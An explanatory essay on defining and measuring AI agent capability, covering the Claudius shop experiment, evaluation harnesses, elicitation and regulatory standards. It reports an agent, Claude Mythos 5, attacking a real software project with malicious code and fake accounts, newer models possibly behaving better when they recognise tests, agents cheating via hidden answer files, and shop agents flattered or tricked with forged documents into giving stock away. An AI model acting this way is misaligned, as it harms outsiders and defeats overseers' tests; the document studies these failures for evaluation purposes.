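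The business's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The worst loss came from metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers often talked it into discounts. After one customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

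None of these decisions needed difficult arithmetic, and a competent shop manager would have avoided most of them. The feedback was much less helpful than Lean's. Lean returns an error message when a proof is faulty, but an agent that sets too low a price pleases the customer at once and sees the loss only later, in the accounts.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considered the required procedures one of the most effective changes, but it had also changed the models and tools, so the experiment can't show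 how much each contributed.

A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the executive wasn't much of a check on Claudius, because it was just as eager to please. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it increased refunds and store credit.

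The agents did worse when customers tried hard to exploit them. In December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let its journalists use a version of the shop in its newsroom. They persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt. Andon Labs added a chief executive to this shop as well, but a journalist still took control with forged company documents.

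These models are at least a year old, so the losses don't show how a current agent would do. The causes of the losses are more likely to last. Customers can flatter an agent or show it forged papers, which doesn't happen when an agent works on a proof, and each concession the agent makes looks reasonable on its own.

### An agent that attacked a real project

The persistence that helps an agent finish a large task can also lead it to do harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5. While pursuing its task, the agent attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe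 form of dishonesty".

The testers had given the agent internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the test did not reflect ordinary use. But an agent that researches a question or buys stock for a shop also needs access to the internet and to other people. Checking whether it finished its task will not reveal whether it harmed a stranger while doing it.

The Institute then replayed the scenario many times to measure how often the model attacked. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance is not a good explanation for what it did.

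Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If they held back because they recognised a test, they might attack more often in real use than in the replays. The Institute chose this scenario because an agent had already misbehaved in it, so the attack rate in the replays can't be used to estimate how often agents attack outsiders during ordinary work.

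## How capability should be defined for agents

When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project in the AI Security Institute's test, it had internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards. Whether the attack shows a capability of the model depends on how much of that set-up the word "capability" covers. Philosophers, AI researchers and regulators draw the line in different places, and five cases bring out their disagreements:

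1. One model gets different scores in two harnesses.
2. An agent reaches its goal by cheating.
3. An agent succeeds only after a person corrects it.
4. An agent succeeds once in twenty attempts.
5. A team of agents outperforms one person.

### Success that isn't luck

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

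Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose the only two environments were a simple game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A program that plays perfect chess but earns nothing in the simple game scores about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learning agent for the same reason.

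Their formula also favours good decisions over lucky ones. In one of their examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands each over if the player says "yes". After a dozen rounds "yes" is clearly the sensible answer, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in round 13. A player who has missed the pattern and says "no" survives by luck. That player does better in this environment but worse on average, because the formula gives less weight to environments that take longer to describe, and a hidden exception lengthens the description.

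Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. The definition is still useful because it covers anything that turns a history of observations into actions, including a model in a harness or a person pressing keys.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea in philosophy, that people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that it has intentions.

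Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding. To detect this, an evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and replace "+" with "plus", which shouldn't. The evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and counts how many of the rest are correct. The evaluator then repeats the process with different prompts and settings, and credits the model with the ability if it succeeds reliably under any one of them.

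Harding and Sharadin's account separates ability from willingness. They argue that safety training, for example, makes a model less likely to try to write hate speech but probably no worse at writing it. Under their account, however, a model might still count as able to write hate speech even if it were trained so well that no prompt could get it to try. They acknowledge this problem and suggest counting only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

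### The best performance an evaluator can get

People who assess the risks of AI usually care more about how much a model could do if someone misused it than about what explains a success. They therefore use elicitation to find the model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that developers and users can improve a trained model in many ways, from careful prompts to external tools, and that evaluators who neglect these will underestimate what it can do.

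The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes elicitation part of a regulatory standard. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models that pose systemic risks, not to complete AI systems, but companies that sign it accept that they should consider the architecture and software that might surround a model, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee these. A company that expects customers to run its model as an agent can't satisfy that principle by testing the model only on single replies.

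The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's detailed requirements. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way signatories expect customers to use it. Suitable measures include changing the prompts, tools, harness and computing budget, and fine-tuning the model (training it further). At least one developer reported flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and success within five attempts in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

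The two matching requirements can lead to different tests. A well-funded criminal group might fine-tune a model and run it thousands of times, while an ordinary customer would do neither, so a single elicited score can't represent both.

Elicitation also can't give risk assessors the upper limit they would like. If evaluators try thirty harnesses and the best one solves 40% of the tasks, the model can solve about 40%, but a thirty-first harness might do better. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. In a safety framework based on the Code, METR (2025) combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins meant to allow for risks that the tests miss.

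Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a capability belongs to the original model or only to the fine-tuned one. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a new model, but they accept that if a little extra training produces an ability, the original probably had it already. They suggest that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. An evaluator could then set a safety margin by estimating how much more computation a likely attacker could use than the evaluator did.

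### Comparisons with people

Other definitions compare AI systems with people. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, rates a system's performance and its autonomy on separate scales. "Competent" performance is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at least at the 90th and "virtuoso" at least at the 99th, while "superhuman" performance exceeds everyone's. The autonomy scale runs from a tool through a consultant and a collaborator to a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes higher autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower level.

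*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score, and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57%. The paper warns that a strength in one area can mask a weakness in another. A long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Scoring each area separately helps identify what a model lacks, but an employer may not mind if an agent looks things up.

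Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. They point out that people today differ little biologically from prehistoric people, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and technology. On this view, an AI system with every available tool should often be compared with a group of people and their tools, which can include AI, and comparing it with an unaided person would be a mistake.

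Power also depends on permission. An agent with the password to a company's bank account has more power than an identical agent without it, though the two are equally skilled. A definition based on power is therefore useful for assessing the damage a system could do, but misleading for comparing models.

### The definitions applied to the five cases

The table applies each definition to the five cases. Several entries are inferences, because the definitions' authors did not discuss every case.

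| Definition | Two harnesses | Cheating | Human correction | Once in twenty | Team against one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments | Two agents with two scores | A success if it earns reward | The person is part of the environment | Earns a twentieth of the reward | The team is one agent |
| Success if the system tries | One ability, shown by the better score | Not evidence of the intended ability | An ability of the user with the model | Usually not an ability | The team may count as a new model |
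| Best elicited performance | The better score | May reveal a different ability | Counts if a likely user could help | Counts if users can retry | Counts if a likely user could run the team |
| Performance and autonomy levels | Rates each complete system | No specific rule | Lower autonomy | Too unreliable for a high level | Compares the team with skilled individuals |
| Human-like profile | Ignores help that hides a weakness | Not evidence of the tested skill | Not the model's own skill | A low score | Compares it with one educated adult |
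| Power over the environment | A better harness adds power | Counts if it changes the world | Power shared with the person | Depends on what one success can do | Compare it with organised people |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro's software tasks in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the range of scores among six leading models in SEAL. They argue that such a score is well defined only for the whole agent.

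Harding and Sharadin would instead say that the model had one ability and that SEAL hid part of it. They define the model narrowly, as the function that assigns a score to each possible next token, and count all the software around it as background conditions. But they allow evaluators to treat anything that stays fixed in every test as part of the model. If a company sells a model only inside one harness, customers never see the model without it, so on both views the capability belongs to the combination of model and harness.

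Legg and Hutter define the goal by the reward, so an agent that earns the reward by cheating has still achieved the goal. Their formula doesn't measure whether the agent did what the test's designer intended.

Harding and Sharadin's test can often detect the difference. Suppose a coding agent finds a hidden file with the expected answers. An evaluator can replace those answers with wrong ones without changing the task. If the agent copies the file, its answers will now be wrong, but if it solves the problem itself, its output will stay the same.

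Discarding the copied answers can overstate an agent's ability, though, a problem METR also faced with GPT-5.6 Sol. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as fewer attempts remain. Risk assessors should also keep the discarded runs, because breaking into a test environment shows some hacking skill.

**Human correction.** An inexperienced programmer might be able to produce malware with a model that could not produce it alone. Harding and Sharadin treat this as an ability of the user with the model, and leave open how it relates to the model's own abilities. Morris and colleagues' separate scales for quality of work and autonomy are more practical, because an evaluator can report high quality and low autonomy together. But one autonomy level covers many kinds of help, so evaluators should also report how many corrections the user made and what they were.

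*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates reliable ability from lucky guesses by setting a minimum probability of success on a given task. If the minimum is 80%, an agent with a 5% chance of success lacks the ability, even though it could sometimes complete the task. Harding and Sharadin also require reliability, but they set a lower threshold for harmful abilities, where even one success may matter.

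An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25% (the 95% interval). If the rate is 5% and the attempts are independent, the agent has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty further attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. That rate may be enough for finding a software vulnerability, if the user can make a hundred attempts and check each result automatically, but it is too low for paying invoices, because about 95 of every hundred payments would be wrong.

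Suppose ten agents finish a job in one day for $2,000, while one person takes ten days and costs $4,000. The agents used ten working days in total, the same as the person, and ten people might also have finished in a day if the job could be divided. The result therefore supports the claim that the team is faster and cheaper than one person, but not that any one agent is more skilled.

### What each user needs to know

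The underlying facts are the success rates of particular models in particular harnesses, with particular budgets and tasks. Most of the disagreement is about how to summarise them. In this invented example, two models attempt the same tasks in three harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 90% | 65% |
| Model B | 70% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

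People who agree on every number in the table can still reach different conclusions about the models. A risk assessor should be more worried about model A, because somebody could run it in harness 3. A company that already uses harness 1 should buy model B. A researcher who wants to know which model does better across harnesses would also choose B, but only if these three harnesses are a reasonable sample.

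Risk assessors need an upper limit on what a system can do, because underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it. They can take the best result from repeated attempts with a large budget and add a safety margin. Harding and Sharadin give a reason to also test the model without its filters. A perfect content filter would stop a product from producing malware, but the underlying model would still have the ability. The filter is enough protection if nobody can remove it, but not if the weights are public.

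A buyer needs to know the cost of each usable result. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is (a + c)/p. Suppose a cheap agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a more reliable one costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person spends $30 worth of time checking each result, a success costs $64 with the cheap agent and about $44 with the reliable one. If software can check the results for free, the costs are $4 and about $11, so the cheap agent is the better choice. The formula holds if checking catches every failure and each retry has the same chance of success.

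Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe two ways to isolate the model's contribution from the harness's. Researchers can test every model in a single specified harness, which gives a clear ranking that may hold only for that harness. They can also test every model in several harnesses and report how much the results vary with the model and with the harness.

A ranking of complete agents can't replace these comparisons, because part of a model's lead may come from a good fit with one harness. Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, so a researcher who looked only at the total would miss the effect.

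### Is there a scale of capability?

All of these summaries can rank systems, but people also want to know how much better one system is than another. On the Celsius scale, a rise from 1 to 2 degrees is as large as a rise from 2 to 3. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps of this kind.

A test score is at best related to what people care about. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but calling them 50% better would be absurd. An extra point can also matter more in one job than in another. Almost all the value of an autopilot may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it usually failed.

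Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its score on each benchmark. On the standard form of this curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% as two. These step sizes come from the assumed curve, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data about as well. The choice of curve has little effect on the broad trend. A larger problem is that people design new benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so an apparent acceleration may come partly from changes in the tests.

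Lewis shows that treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions, even though they are measured in a real unit. He gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a little below METR's January estimate, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added more than all previous AI research combined. Counted in doublings, the upgrade added 1.3, compared with about six between GPT-4, at four minutes, and Opus 4.5.

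Lewis also found that each 6-percentage-point gain in score on METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. He suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would mean the exponential growth partly reflects how people perform. But he acknowledges that time might be the better measure of what matters, and the data can't show which measure is better.

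Despite the objection, we can still say that one model is better than another at some kind of work, though less confidently when the test is a poor match for the work. We can sometimes also rank differences in capability by size. Lewis compares this to democracy, which has no natural unit, although the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. He also recommends measuring particular effects in their own units, such as the number of security incidents, and considers economic measures the least bad summary. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much capability it added.

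A success rate on a fixed set of jobs is one of these specific quantities. For a company with 1,000 similar jobs a month, each rise of ten percentage points means 100 more finished jobs, whether the rate starts at 50% or 80%. Applying a risk threshold takes even less information, because the assessor only has to judge whether a system is above or below it.

The objection is more serious for attempts to calculate a model's share of an agent's success. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 50% to 80% in a plain harness and from 80% to 94% in a good one. The gain is 30 percentage points in the plain harness and 14 in the good one, so the good harness seems to halve the model's contribution. But the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1 in the plain harness and from 4:1 to about 16:1 in the good one, a fourfold improvement both times. Hardy and colleagues calculate their shares from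 the logarithm of the odds, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues use ordinary scores. The two methods could divide the credit differently from the same data.

### A full capability statement

No single number serves every user, so a claim about an agent's capability should include enough detail for each user to draw their own conclusions. The table gives this detail for one published result, Claude Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index.

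| Item | Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Harness | Claude Code, with a second AI agent as critic |
| Tools | A Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a tool for operating graphical programs |
| Permissions | Use of the desktop and the client's files, but no contact with the client |
| Budget | Up to $150 and 24 hours per project |
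| Human help | A written brief; the critic that reviewed drafts was an AI agent |
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, excluding physical work and long waits for results |
| Scoring rule | Two of three human judges must find the work at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit |
| Success rate | 15.8%, or 38 projects (95% interval about 12% to 21%) |
| Human baseline | One professional's finished work per project, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200; no success rate for a second freelancer |

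A buyer can use these entries to estimate the cost per accepted project. If every run had spent its full $150, the 240 projects would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each accepted one, excluding the cost of checking the work. The real figure is lower if many runs stopped early, so the average spend would be more useful than the cap. A risk assessor can read the 15.8% acceptance rate as what the agent could do with this harness and budget, though a larger budget might raise it. A researcher cannot separate the model's contribution from the critic's using this result alone.

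Repeated runs would also make the statement more useful. A rate of 15.8% could mean that the agent completes the same 38 projects every time and fails the rest, or that it has about a one-in-six chance on every project. In the first case, a client could learn which projects to delegate and stop paying for the others. In the second, the client would have to check every piece of work, but could get more projects finished by running the agent again.
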